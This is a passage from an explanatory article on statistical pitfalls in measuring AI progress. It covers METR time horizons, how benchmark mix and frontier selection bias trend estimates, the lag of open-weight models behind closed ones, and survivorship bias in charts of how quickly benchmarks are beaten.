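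METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgment, and trends on these are much harder to fit. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The evaluation designs have improved somewhat, as METR rated the best ones "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But two verbal grades cannot yield a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

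## Trends in coding and mathematics compared with other subjects

METR's time horizons come from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), the METR researcher said METR chose these areas because the AI risks it worries about most depend on these skills, a program can check the answers, and AI developers concentrate on the same areas. Rein accepted that developers' focus on these areas could lead METR to overestimate what AI can do in other fields. It could also make progress in those fields look faster than it is.

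### Nine benchmarks from different fields

In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. Four test mathematics or coding (MATH, the Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified). The other five cover science questions (GPQA Diamond), operating a computer (OSWorld), questions about videos (Video-MME), robot arms (RLBench) and self-driving cars (Tesla FSD). METR's announcement, quoted in the blog post *Jolting hypothesis confirmed* (2025), gives a median doubling time of about four months and a range of 2.5 to 17 months. Over a year, a horizon grows 28-fold at the fastest rate, 8-fold at the median and 1.6-fold at the slowest.

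Rein recalled that self-driving had a longer doubling time, though its growth could still be exponential. On question-answering benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, doubling times and horizons were close to those on METR's tasks.

Computer use was far behind, but Rein remembered its doubling time as similar to those in other domains. The best models had a horizon of about two minutes on OSWorld, compared with an hour or more on many reasoning and coding benchmarks. A 30-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at the median pace. Rein said he didn't really understand the gap, but noted that models seem weaker at tasks that involve more than text. METR suggested in its announcement that poor tooling might be a cause. If so, better tools could raise the horizon suddenly, and a trend line through the jump would show an acceleration due mostly to the tools.

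The four-month median doubling time is much shorter than METR's original figure of seven months, but the two cover different periods, so the gap doesn't show that other fields are improving faster than software. The seven-month figure covers models since 2019, while several of the nine benchmarks, including OSWorld, date from 2024. According to Rein, the first version of METR's own chart, from December 2024, used only that year's models and already showed a four-month doubling time.

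The median also depends on which benchmarks METR could use. Four of the nine cover mathematics and coding, where progress is fast, so only one other benchmark has to show fast progress for the median to be fast too.

### Estimating horizons without measured human times

For the nine outside benchmarks METR used human times where they existed and otherwise estimated them, with methods that Rein called "scrappier".

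*Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that people take a median of about 112 seconds per OSWorld task, and that the best AI systems at the time of writing scored a little over 40%. If every task took the median time, METR's success curve with a slope β of 1 would give a time horizon of about 75 seconds, the same order of magnitude as METR's estimate of two minutes.

The value of β strongly affects the doubling time. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 20% to 80% in a year.

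| β | Growth of the horizon in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 6 months |
| 1 | 16 times | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 256 times | 1.5 months |

The scores are the same in every row. If longer tasks are barely harder than short ones, β is small and an ordinary rise in scores produces a very large rise in the horizon. Doubling times from two fields are therefore comparable only if task length predicts difficulty about equally well in both.

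In some fields, the time a task takes a person is a poor predictor of its difficulty. Podcast host Daniel Filan compared multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Each takes a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR tries to leave expertise out of its measure because models already answer expert-level science questions and still fail at much more ordinary work. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* notes that AI can easily find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

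Estimated times can also make progress look faster than it is if they exaggerate the difference between short and long tasks. Suppose a benchmark's tasks really take people between 10 and 100 minutes, but the estimates run from 5 to 200. A model that progresses from the shortest tasks to the longest has made 3.3 doublings in task length, but 5.3 according to the estimates. A true doubling time of four months would then appear as 2.5 months. This may affect the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with estimated human times. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports a doubling time of under three months on that benchmark, less than half the seven months on METR's own tasks.

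Even when human solving times are measured, researchers must choose whose times to use. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical puzzles and uses the five fastest people as its baseline. The paper warns that each model's time horizon is sensitive to this choice and that its trend line is based on only seven data points.

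### How the mix of subjects changes an index

An index that combines several subjects can rise faster over time even if progress in each subject stays steady. Suppose coding improves by 20 points a year and every other subject by 5. The index is a weighted average in which coding initially counts for 30%, so it rises by 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 points a year. After two years, the analyst adds new coding benchmarks, which raises coding's weight to 70%. The index now rises by 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 5 = 15.5 points a year.

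| Year | Coding | Other subjects | Coding's weight for the next year | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 30% | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 105 | 30% | 109.5 |
| 2 | 140 | 110 | 70% | 119 |
| 3 | 160 | 115 | 70% | 134.5 |
| 4 | 180 | 120 | | 150 |

The index rises 1.6 times as fast after the change, although both subjects improved steadily throughout. The table shows the index with its two versions joined at year 2. Joining them leaves the steeper slope but removes a 12-point jump that would otherwise appear on the day of the change, because coding is already 30 points ahead by then.

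The mix of benchmarks in real indices does change. Bogaart and colleagues reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI had begun tracking 13 more benchmarks, seven of which are also used to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The mix of subjects can shift even if the list of benchmarks stays the same, because saturated benchmarks lose influence. In a least-squares fit of the ECI formula, a benchmark's influence on a model's estimated ability is roughly proportional to (α × s × (1 − s))², where α is the benchmark's slope and s is the model's expected score. A benchmark on which the model scores 50% counts about 160 times as much as an equally steep one on which it scores 98%. In the current Bayesian version, which assumes less noise near the top of the range, the ratio is about 13 if the two benchmarks have the same noise level. If tests of general knowledge saturate before coding tests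 do, the estimated abilities of the newest models will depend mostly on coding.

The ECI is partly protected from changes in the mix of benchmarks, unlike a weighted average. If coding always improved four times as fast as other subjects, measured in log-odds, the fit could give coding benchmarks slopes four times as steep. The index would then rise at a steady rate whatever the mix, as long as enough models were tested on both kinds of benchmark. This no longer works if the ratio changes. If only coding speeds up, an index made up mostly of coding benchmarks will show nearly all of the speed-up, and a more balanced index will show less.

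AI progress may have sped up more in programming and mathematics than in other subjects after 2024. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures but cautions that they are concentrated in these two subjects. Answers in both subjects are easy to check automatically, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

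### Evidence for one general ability

The mix of subjects would matter little if one underlying ability determined how well models did in all of them, and there is a good deal of evidence for such an ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* covers 15 benchmarks, sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. For each pair of benchmarks, it compares the rankings of the models that had taken both. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so a model that does well in mathematics usually does well in coding too.

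Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models. Five models in random order would produce a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Another problem, according to Epoch AI, is that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to correlate with each other for a trivial reason. METR's results run from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench includes only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

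Another way to look for a general ability is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the rest. Zhu (2026) applied it in *One Capability or Many?* to 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. The first component accounted for 79% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a related method, to ten benchmarks and 156 models, and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. Both studies used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so neither independently confirms the other.

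Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a weaker general component in Epoch AI's own data, where it captures about half the variation. It also finds signs of a second component, though this is only borderline significant. Models that rank high on the second component do better than their general ability predicts on OSWorld and on The Agent Company, a simulated workplace, and worse on Video-MME and the hardest level of FrontierMath. The top five are all Claude models, and GPT-5 is among the bottom five. Ho and colleagues summarise the profile as strong coding with poor vision and mathematics.

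Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. One deep ability may improve performance in every subject, or the abilities may be separate and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. If the second explanation is right, a change in developers' priorities could make the trends in different subjects diverge.

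### Why correlated subjects can have different trends

In the invented example, coding rises from 100 to 180 while the other subjects rise from 100 to 120. The correlation between the two is 1, although coding improves four times as fast. A correlation measures how reliably two things rise together, and multiplying one of them by four doesn't change it. Principal component analysis usually starts by rescaling every benchmark to the same spread, which removes the difference in pace. In this example, it would find a single component that accounts for all the variation.

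Rank correlations are even less informative about the pace of progress. If coding scores had risen by 5 points a year at first and 30 a year later, while scores in the other subjects rose by 5 a year throughout, both sets of scores would still rank the models in the same order, and their rank correlation would stay at 1 despite the sixfold acceleration in coding.

Real benchmark scores can be highly correlated and still rise at very different rates. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found an average correlation of 0.82 among eight benchmarks. Yet scores rose by 9 percentage points a year on MMLU and by 34 on MATH, nearly four times as fast. Part of that difference is due to saturation, as the curve Krakauer fitted to the best MMLU scores levels off at 94%. Percentage points on two different tests also aren't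 equal units.

Krakauer also removed each benchmark's time trend and compared the remaining differences in scores, to test whether a model that is good for its date in one subject is also good for its date in others. For 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor. Removing the effect of release date lowered that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. The general ability therefore persists after accounting for release date, but the shared rise in scores over time makes it look stronger than it is.

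Zhu also tested whether several factors are useful for prediction. For each of four benchmarks that imitate paid work or tool use, Zhu predicted scores from the other 11 benchmarks. With linear methods, which gave the most accurate predictions overall, using three factors was modestly more accurate than using one. With methods based on decision trees, using one factor was more accurate.

### Indices for single subjects

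The mathematics and software versions of the ECI can't be used to compare how fast the two subjects are progressing, because Epoch AI scales both to the general pace. A direct comparison would need a separate index for each subject without that scaling. According to Epoch AI, the existing versions can still show a one-off jump, or a family of models catching up within a subject.

In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude score higher on the software index than on the general index. They score lower on the mathematics index, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the difference was less than one point. If that gap has narrowed, Claude's mathematics score has recently improved faster than its general score. This improvement is relative to other models, so it doesn't show whether AI as a whole is progressing quickly or slowly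 in mathematics.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index, on which scores had followed a straight line since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). These leads are measured against the cybersecurity trend, so they don't show whether AI is progressing faster in cybersecurity than in other subjects.

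The choice of tests affected this result too. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were nearly saturated, which hid much of Mythos Preview's lead. Some evaluators had also tested an earlier, weaker version of it. The gap became clear on newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Like most of the benchmarks in the index, these measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering weaknesses in source code, so the cybersecurity trend mainly shows progress in exploiting known ones.

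A September 2026 version of the ECI replaces each model's single ability score with four, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The weights given to these scores differ between benchmarks. The researchers also included results from people, who easily solve some puzzles that AI models fail but do poorly on science questions that the models can answer, and a single scale can't represent both patterns. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index, but because the data included people, this doesn't prove that four scales are necessary for AI models alone.

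The researchers saw no slowdown in progress on puzzles, science or practical tasks, and a possible acceleration on practical tasks with the latest releases. The evidence is thin, because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Repeated fits to these scores alone produced different ability estimates, so the researchers added an assumption that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last, and by more after a longer gap. For models with few scores, this assumption builds some steady progress into the results. To limit this effect, the researchers based their trends mainly on models with well-measured abilities.

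No trend was drawn for the older question-answering tests. The eight benchmarks that most clearly define the ability these tests measure had no results for any model released after mid-2024, so the data cannot show whether progress on them has since continued, slowed or stopped.

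## Record-setting models, all models and the open-weight gap

Most trend lines for AI progress include only record-setting models. They show how the best available model improves, which matters for predicting when AI will first manage a particular task. A trend line through all models shows how the typical release changes. The typical release is closer to what most people use, but it also depends on which products companies choose to sell.

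OpenAI's releases show how far the trend in record-setting models can diverge from the trend in all models. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro, both released in December 2025, score 153.7 and 154.2 on the ECI. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 (156.1), GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) and two small, cheap versions, mini (148.7) and nano (146.2). The best score rose by 3.5 points in those three months, while the average score of the new releases fell from 154.0 to 152.2.

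A frontier line has the opposite problem because it leaves out major releases that don't set a record, such as Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Following only the main numbered releases avoids both problems but requires deciding which releases are the main ones. Epoch AI used this approach in one of its four ways of preparing data.

### The effect of taking the maximum

The ability of the best model in a group depends on the number of models as well as their quality. If abilities follow a bell curve, the chance that all of n models fall below a level x is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. About 97.7% of the curve lies below the point two standard deviations above the mean, so the chance that at least one model exceeds that point is 21% for ten models and 90% for a hundred. On average, the best of 10 models is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is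 2.51.

Measuring progress by each year's best score exaggerates the pace only when the number of releases grows. Suppose companies release 10 models one year and 100 the next, and the typical model doesn't improve. If models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 ECI points, the best score should still rise by about 4.8 points, or roughly four months of progress at the recent frontier pace of 14 points a year. If the number of releases stays constant while the typical model improves steadily, each year's best model stays about the same distance above the average, so the best and average scores rise at about the same rate.

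Some models would set records even if the field made no progress. Among n models of random quality, the expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reported 23 records among 324 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Chance alone would give about six, so the improvement is real. But the frontier line drawn through these records uses only 7% of the models.

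Testing a model under more settings also gives it more chances at a high score. When a model had scores under several settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. Epoch AI's May data list Claude Opus 4.6 with at least five settings for how much it may think before answering, an option that older models didn't have. If five settings were equally good and each score had a random error of 2 percentage points, the highest of the five scores would be 2.3 points too high on average.

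Test settings can also change results substantially. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours on cybersecurity tasks with a budget of two million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress. A frontier built from each model's best setting therefore partly reflects how much computing the testers used.

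Measurement error adds a further bias, because models with record scores are more likely than others to have been lucky. Suppose ten models differ in true ability with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(9 + 4) = 3.6 points, and the best score is expected to be 5.5 points above the average. On average, only 9/13 of that lead is real. The other 1.7 points or so are luck, equivalent to about six weeks of progress at 14 points a year. After a lucky record, a later model may be better and still not set a new one, so the frontier shows too large a jump followed by a false pause.

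An alternative is quantile regression, which the economists Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978. It uses all the models to fit a line with a chosen share of them, say 90%, below it. It finds this line by penalising a point above it nine times as heavily as a point the same distance below it. The 90% level of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean whether there are ten models or a thousand, so extra releases don't raise it by themselves. One lucky score also hardly moves it. Many small, cheap models would still pull the line down, and it gives little information about the single best model.

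### Reading a lag between two frontiers

When analysts compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private, the result depends on which models they choose from each group. To measure the lag, they calculate how much earlier a closed model first reached the best open model's score. On a chart of scores over time, this lag is the horizontal distance between the open and closed frontiers, and the vertical distance is the gap in points on a given date.

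Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the open-weight gap with the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which estimates ability much as the ECI does. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights became public on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

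A lag measured on release day is therefore shorter than the average lag. If a new open model came out every four months and was always two months behind at release, the lag would grow from two months to six before the next release, and average four.

Analysts also have to choose which closed model to compare against when an open model's score falls between two closed ones. In Epoch AI's May data, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 153.5. The lag is five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro, which had already passed Kimi K2.6's score, and more than eight months if measured from GPT-5, which had the closest score.

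Epoch AI's own estimate of the lag between open and closed models for January to May 2026 is four months. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. An open model passed this test if it came out ahead in at least 5% of refits on randomly resampled scores. If Epoch AI had required the open model to have the higher best estimate, the lag would have been six months. Noisier scores make the more lenient 5% test easier to pass, which shortens the estimated lag. The average gap was 8 ECI points, or nearly seven months at 14 points a year, which is closer to the estimate from the stricter rule.

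Converting a gap in points to a lag in months depends on how fast the best closed models improve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, with closed models handling tasks 1.74 times as long. That estimate assumes closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months. At METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, the same ratio would mean a lag of less than three months.

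### The same models, two to eight months behind

Several groups tested the same two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June, so differences between models can't explain their disagreement. yaroslavvb read the lags from version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which includes science questions, a very hard general exam and tasks in a computer terminal. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the other model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both on cybersecurity alone for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

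| Evaluation | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.1 (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| All subjects (CAISI) | about 8 months | about 6 months |
| Cybersecurity (CAISI) | no estimate | about 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects for DeepSeek V4 Pro:

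- Cybersecurity: CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges.
- Software: SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language.
- Science: FrontierScience and GPQA Diamond.
- Abstract reasoning: the semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2.
- Mathematics: three sets of school competition problems.

DeepSeek V4 Pro almost matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 96% or 97% on all three mathematics tests. It was far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond (32% against 71%), ARC-AGI-2 (46% against 79%) and PortBench (44% against 78%). CAISI gave each subject equal weight, so these last three tests made up about half the total. If CAISI had weighted each benchmark equally, they would have made up a third, and the lag would probably have been shorter.

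On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, its model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months older. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes its selection more trustworthy than a developer's, but the weights it gives them may not suit every purpose.

The difference may arise partly because open-model developers tune their models to public tests. Epoch AI considers this plausible because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and warns that its four-month figure may therefore be too low. But tuning can't be the whole explanation, because open models have done badly on public tests too. DeepSeek V4 Pro did as badly on CTF-Archive, which CAISI describes as public, as on the unpublished PortBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 21% on the public ExploitBench against GPT-5.5's 41%. Open models also seem weaker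 at long, practical tasks, which these tests include but school mathematics doesn't.

CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six months for GLM-5.2. The GLM-5.2 assessment did not test abstract reasoning, one of the areas in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done worst, so the two results do not show that the lag shrank.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the gap between the best closed and the best open model widened from 3 points to 12 when it replaced its index with version 5 in October 2026. Version 5 gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions, and 60% of it uses private questions or answers. The new tests are also harder, so the switch doesn't separate the effect of secrecy from that of difficulty.

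The 12-point figure depends on counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open model before anyone could download it. The best models with weights already available scored 32, 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*). Including the model a week before its release therefore made more difference than the new benchmarks did.

An average can also hide large differences between tests, and the newsletter Interconnects criticizes the Artificial Analysis index for this. In April 2026, when the overall gap was 6 points, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported that the three leading open models scored between 4% and 12% on CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which GPT-5.5 scored 27%.

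For cybersecurity, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry found a lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index, as Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so the lag would be six or seven months depending on which GPT model it is measured from. CAISI and AISI found a shorter lag of four months for GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks, but they measured it at release, while Epoch AI's figure also includes any time since GLM-5.3 came out. Some scores on the cyber index rest on only a few tests.

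Estimates differ on whether the gap is widening or narrowing, as well as on its size. On the general index, Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag shrank, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated the shrinking lag on a headline index to zero on the date in its title. The average lag across separate metrics was flat at just under five months, however, and much of the apparent catching up came from coding. On 3 December, the best open model was still three months behind by Raschka's measure.

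All these estimates compare open models with the closed models that outsiders can test. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the true lag is longer.

### Two estimates of algorithmic progress

The choice of frontier also changes estimates of how quickly training methods improve. Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's ability C depends on the computing power F used to train it:

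C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures the benefit of extra computing power, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, so training with ten times as much computing power adds 0.39 units of ability. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Among the models with record ability, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means that computing needs fell about sixfold a year. Among the models with record values of b, which Ho and colleagues call the frontier of algorithmic quality, computing needs fell about ninefold a year. Over three years, the first rate cuts the computing needed by a factor of about 216 and the second by a factor of about 729.

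The two frontiers can contain different models. Suppose one model has an ability of 2.5 and another has 2.3, but the first used ten times as much computing power. The first holds the ability record, but with the second model's computing power it would have scored only 2.11. The second model's b is therefore 0.19 higher and its training was about three times as efficient, yet the sixfold estimate leaves it out.

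Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of 1 to 50 times a year for the ability frontier and 3 to 40 for algorithmic quality. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models alone gives a fourfold fall for both frontiers, while estimating it from Llama 3.1 gives falls of 20-fold and 30-fold. Adding distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones, lowers the sixfold estimate to about fivefold.

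Errors in the estimates of computing power can also put the wrong models on the frontier of algorithmic quality. If a model used twice as much computing power as estimated, its b comes out 0.12 too high, equal to almost five months of progress at 0.297 a year. Models whose computing power is underestimated are therefore more likely to set records. This would steepen the trend if the estimates for newer models were less reliable, and Epoch AI does rate its estimate for GPT-5 as "speculative", compared with "likely" for GPT-4.

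## The claim that benchmarks are beaten ever faster

Another common argument that AI progress is accelerating does not rely on a composite index. The argument is that models take less and less time to match human performance on new benchmarks. It usually comes with a chart that has one line per benchmark, where the lines for old benchmarks climb slowly to human level and those for recent ones are almost vertical.

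The chart first appeared in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). *Dynabench* says that models once needed decades to pass estimates of human performance on a benchmark, and now routinely did so within a few years. Models saturated GLUE, a collection of language tests, within a year. By 2021 they also ranked above people on its harder replacement, SuperGLUE.

Kiela and colleagues used the chart to argue that fixed benchmarks had become poor measures. They did not think models had reached human ability in language, and they proposed a platform where people write new questions that fool the current best model. Models that scored over 90% on two standard tests of logical inference between sentences could not exceed 50% on the later rounds of these questions.

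### How the chart was made and copied

Four researchers, Kiela among them, updated the chart in 2023 in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* and gave the formula behind it:

scaled score = (score − human score)/|starting score − human score|

The starting score is the best model's score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every line therefore starts at −1 and reaches 0 at human level. Suppose people score 90% on two benchmarks, and the best model starts at 80% on one and 10% on the other. Both lines rise from −1 to 0, although models have to gain 10 points on the first and 80 on the second. The steepness of a line shows how long models took to close the gap, but not how large it was.

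Kiela and colleagues described their selection only as "popular benchmarks", and the 2023 update added well-known tests of language models. The website Our World in Data publishes the combined data in *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, and its version still ends in 2023. Stanford's yearly AI Index has a similar chart with its own scale, most recently in the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026). Only four benchmarks appear in both charts.

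| | Our World in Data | AI Index 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In both | ImageNet, SQuAD 2.0, SuperGLUE, MMLU | ImageNet, SQuAD 2.0, SuperGLUE, MMLU |
| In one only | MNIST, Switchboard, SQuAD 1.1, GLUE, HellaSwag, GSM8K, HumanEval, BIG-Bench Hard | VQA, MATH, GPQA Diamond, MMMU, AIME, SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld |
| Scale | Starting score = −100, human score = 0 | Best model of each year as a percentage of the human score |
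| Years | 1998 to 2023 | 2012 to 2025 |

The AI Index's editors also choose which benchmarks to cover. For the 2023 edition, they analysed about 50 and kept just over 20, according to Stanford HAI's interview *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*. They left some out because scores had barely moved. Scores can stall because they are already close to the maximum or because models have stopped improving well below it. Leaving out benchmarks of the second kind makes progress on the rest look more typical than it is.

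Both charts spread widely. *Science* used the Dynabench chart in 2022, and *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) cites a similar figure from the 2025 International AI Safety Report. *Nature* printed the AI Index's 2024 version under the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024), objected that a model can outscore people on a benchmark called "reading comprehension" without being better than them at reading comprehension. Models may have seen the questions in training or rely on shortcuts. One system for recognising skin cancer had learned to detect rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant tumours.

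### Why recent benchmarks look short-lived

Mitchell's objection is about what it means to reach human level. The claim that models reach that level ever faster has a separate problem, which would remain even if every benchmark were a perfect test.

Suppose every benchmark takes a whole number of years from one to eight to beat, with each number equally likely, and that these odds never change. The true average is 4.5 years. An analyst in 2026 collects all the benchmarks that models have beaten and sorts them by launch year.

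| Launch year | Share already beaten | Average time to beat those |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 100% | 4.5 years |
| 2018 | 100% | 4.5 years |
| 2020 | 75% | 3.5 years |
| 2022 | 50% | 2.5 years |
| 2023 | 37.5% | 2 years |
| 2024 | 25% | 1.5 years |
| 2025 | 12.5% | 1 year |

Models took an average of two years to beat the benchmarks launched in 2023, because the data can include only those beaten after one, two or three years. The other five-eighths are still unbeaten. From 2018 on, the average falls by half a year with each launch year, even though progress in this field has not sped up. Someone who extended that line would predict that models will beat the 2027 benchmarks on the day they come out.

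This effect is weaker in the published charts than in the example, because the charts include some benchmarks on which models had not yet reached human level. Models were still below that level on BIG-Bench Hard in the 2023 update, and on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld in the 2026 AI Index. But choosing famous benchmarks probably biases the charts in the same direction, because the old tests that are still famous tend to be the ones that took models a long time to beat. A test from the 1990s that models beat within a year would have been of little use afterwards, and few people would remember it today.

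Famous benchmarks are also a small minority. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) found that the most popular 22% of language datasets with first results in 2018 appeared in as many papers as all the others together.

### Keeping the unbeaten benchmarks in the data

Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis, since many patients are still alive when the study ends. They use survival analysis, which keeps these patients in the data. A patient who is still alive after three years counts as having survived at least three years, which statisticians call a censored observation.

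The standard method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, starts with the benchmarks still unbeaten and under observation at each age and calculates the share that stayed unbeaten for another year. Multiplying the shares up to a given age gives the proportion of benchmarks that survive to that age. The table applies the method to eight benchmarks each from 2021, 2023 and 2025 in the invented field, again as seen in 2026.

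| Year of life | Unbeaten at the start | Beaten that year | Share surviving the year | Share surviving so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 3 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 14 | 2 | 6/7 | 75% |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 5/6 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 37.5% |

The number in the second column drops from 24 to 14 because models beat three benchmarks and the seven unbeaten ones from 2025 have not yet had a second year. Half of all benchmarks in this field go unbeaten for four years. Averaging only the nine beaten benchmarks would give 2.4 years. The method cannot estimate the average for all the benchmarks because none has been observed beyond year five.

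To test for acceleration, an analyst would compare early and late benchmarks at the same age. In the invented field, 62.5% of the benchmarks from 2016 survived three years, and so did 62.5% of those from 2023. With real data one could use the regression model that David Cox introduced in 1972:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βy)

Here h(t) is the rate at which models beat benchmarks of age t that have not yet been beaten, h₀(t) is that rate for benchmarks launched in a reference year, and y is the number of years from the reference year to a benchmark's launch. A positive β means that models beat newer benchmarks faster than they beat older ones at the same age.

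Survival analysis assumes that a benchmark's chance of dropping out of the data doesn't depend on how close models are to beating it, which is doubtful. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no scores for MMLU or MATH-500. Developers may omit a benchmark because it is saturated, because of cost, or because the result would not help their case. The estimated lifetimes will be too long if developers drop tests that models are about to beat, and too short if researchers give up on tests where models make no headway.

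Many benchmarks have results from too few dates to show a trend. Ott and colleagues collected 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks from the website Papers With Code, and only 51% had results from three or more dates.

### Surveys of saturation

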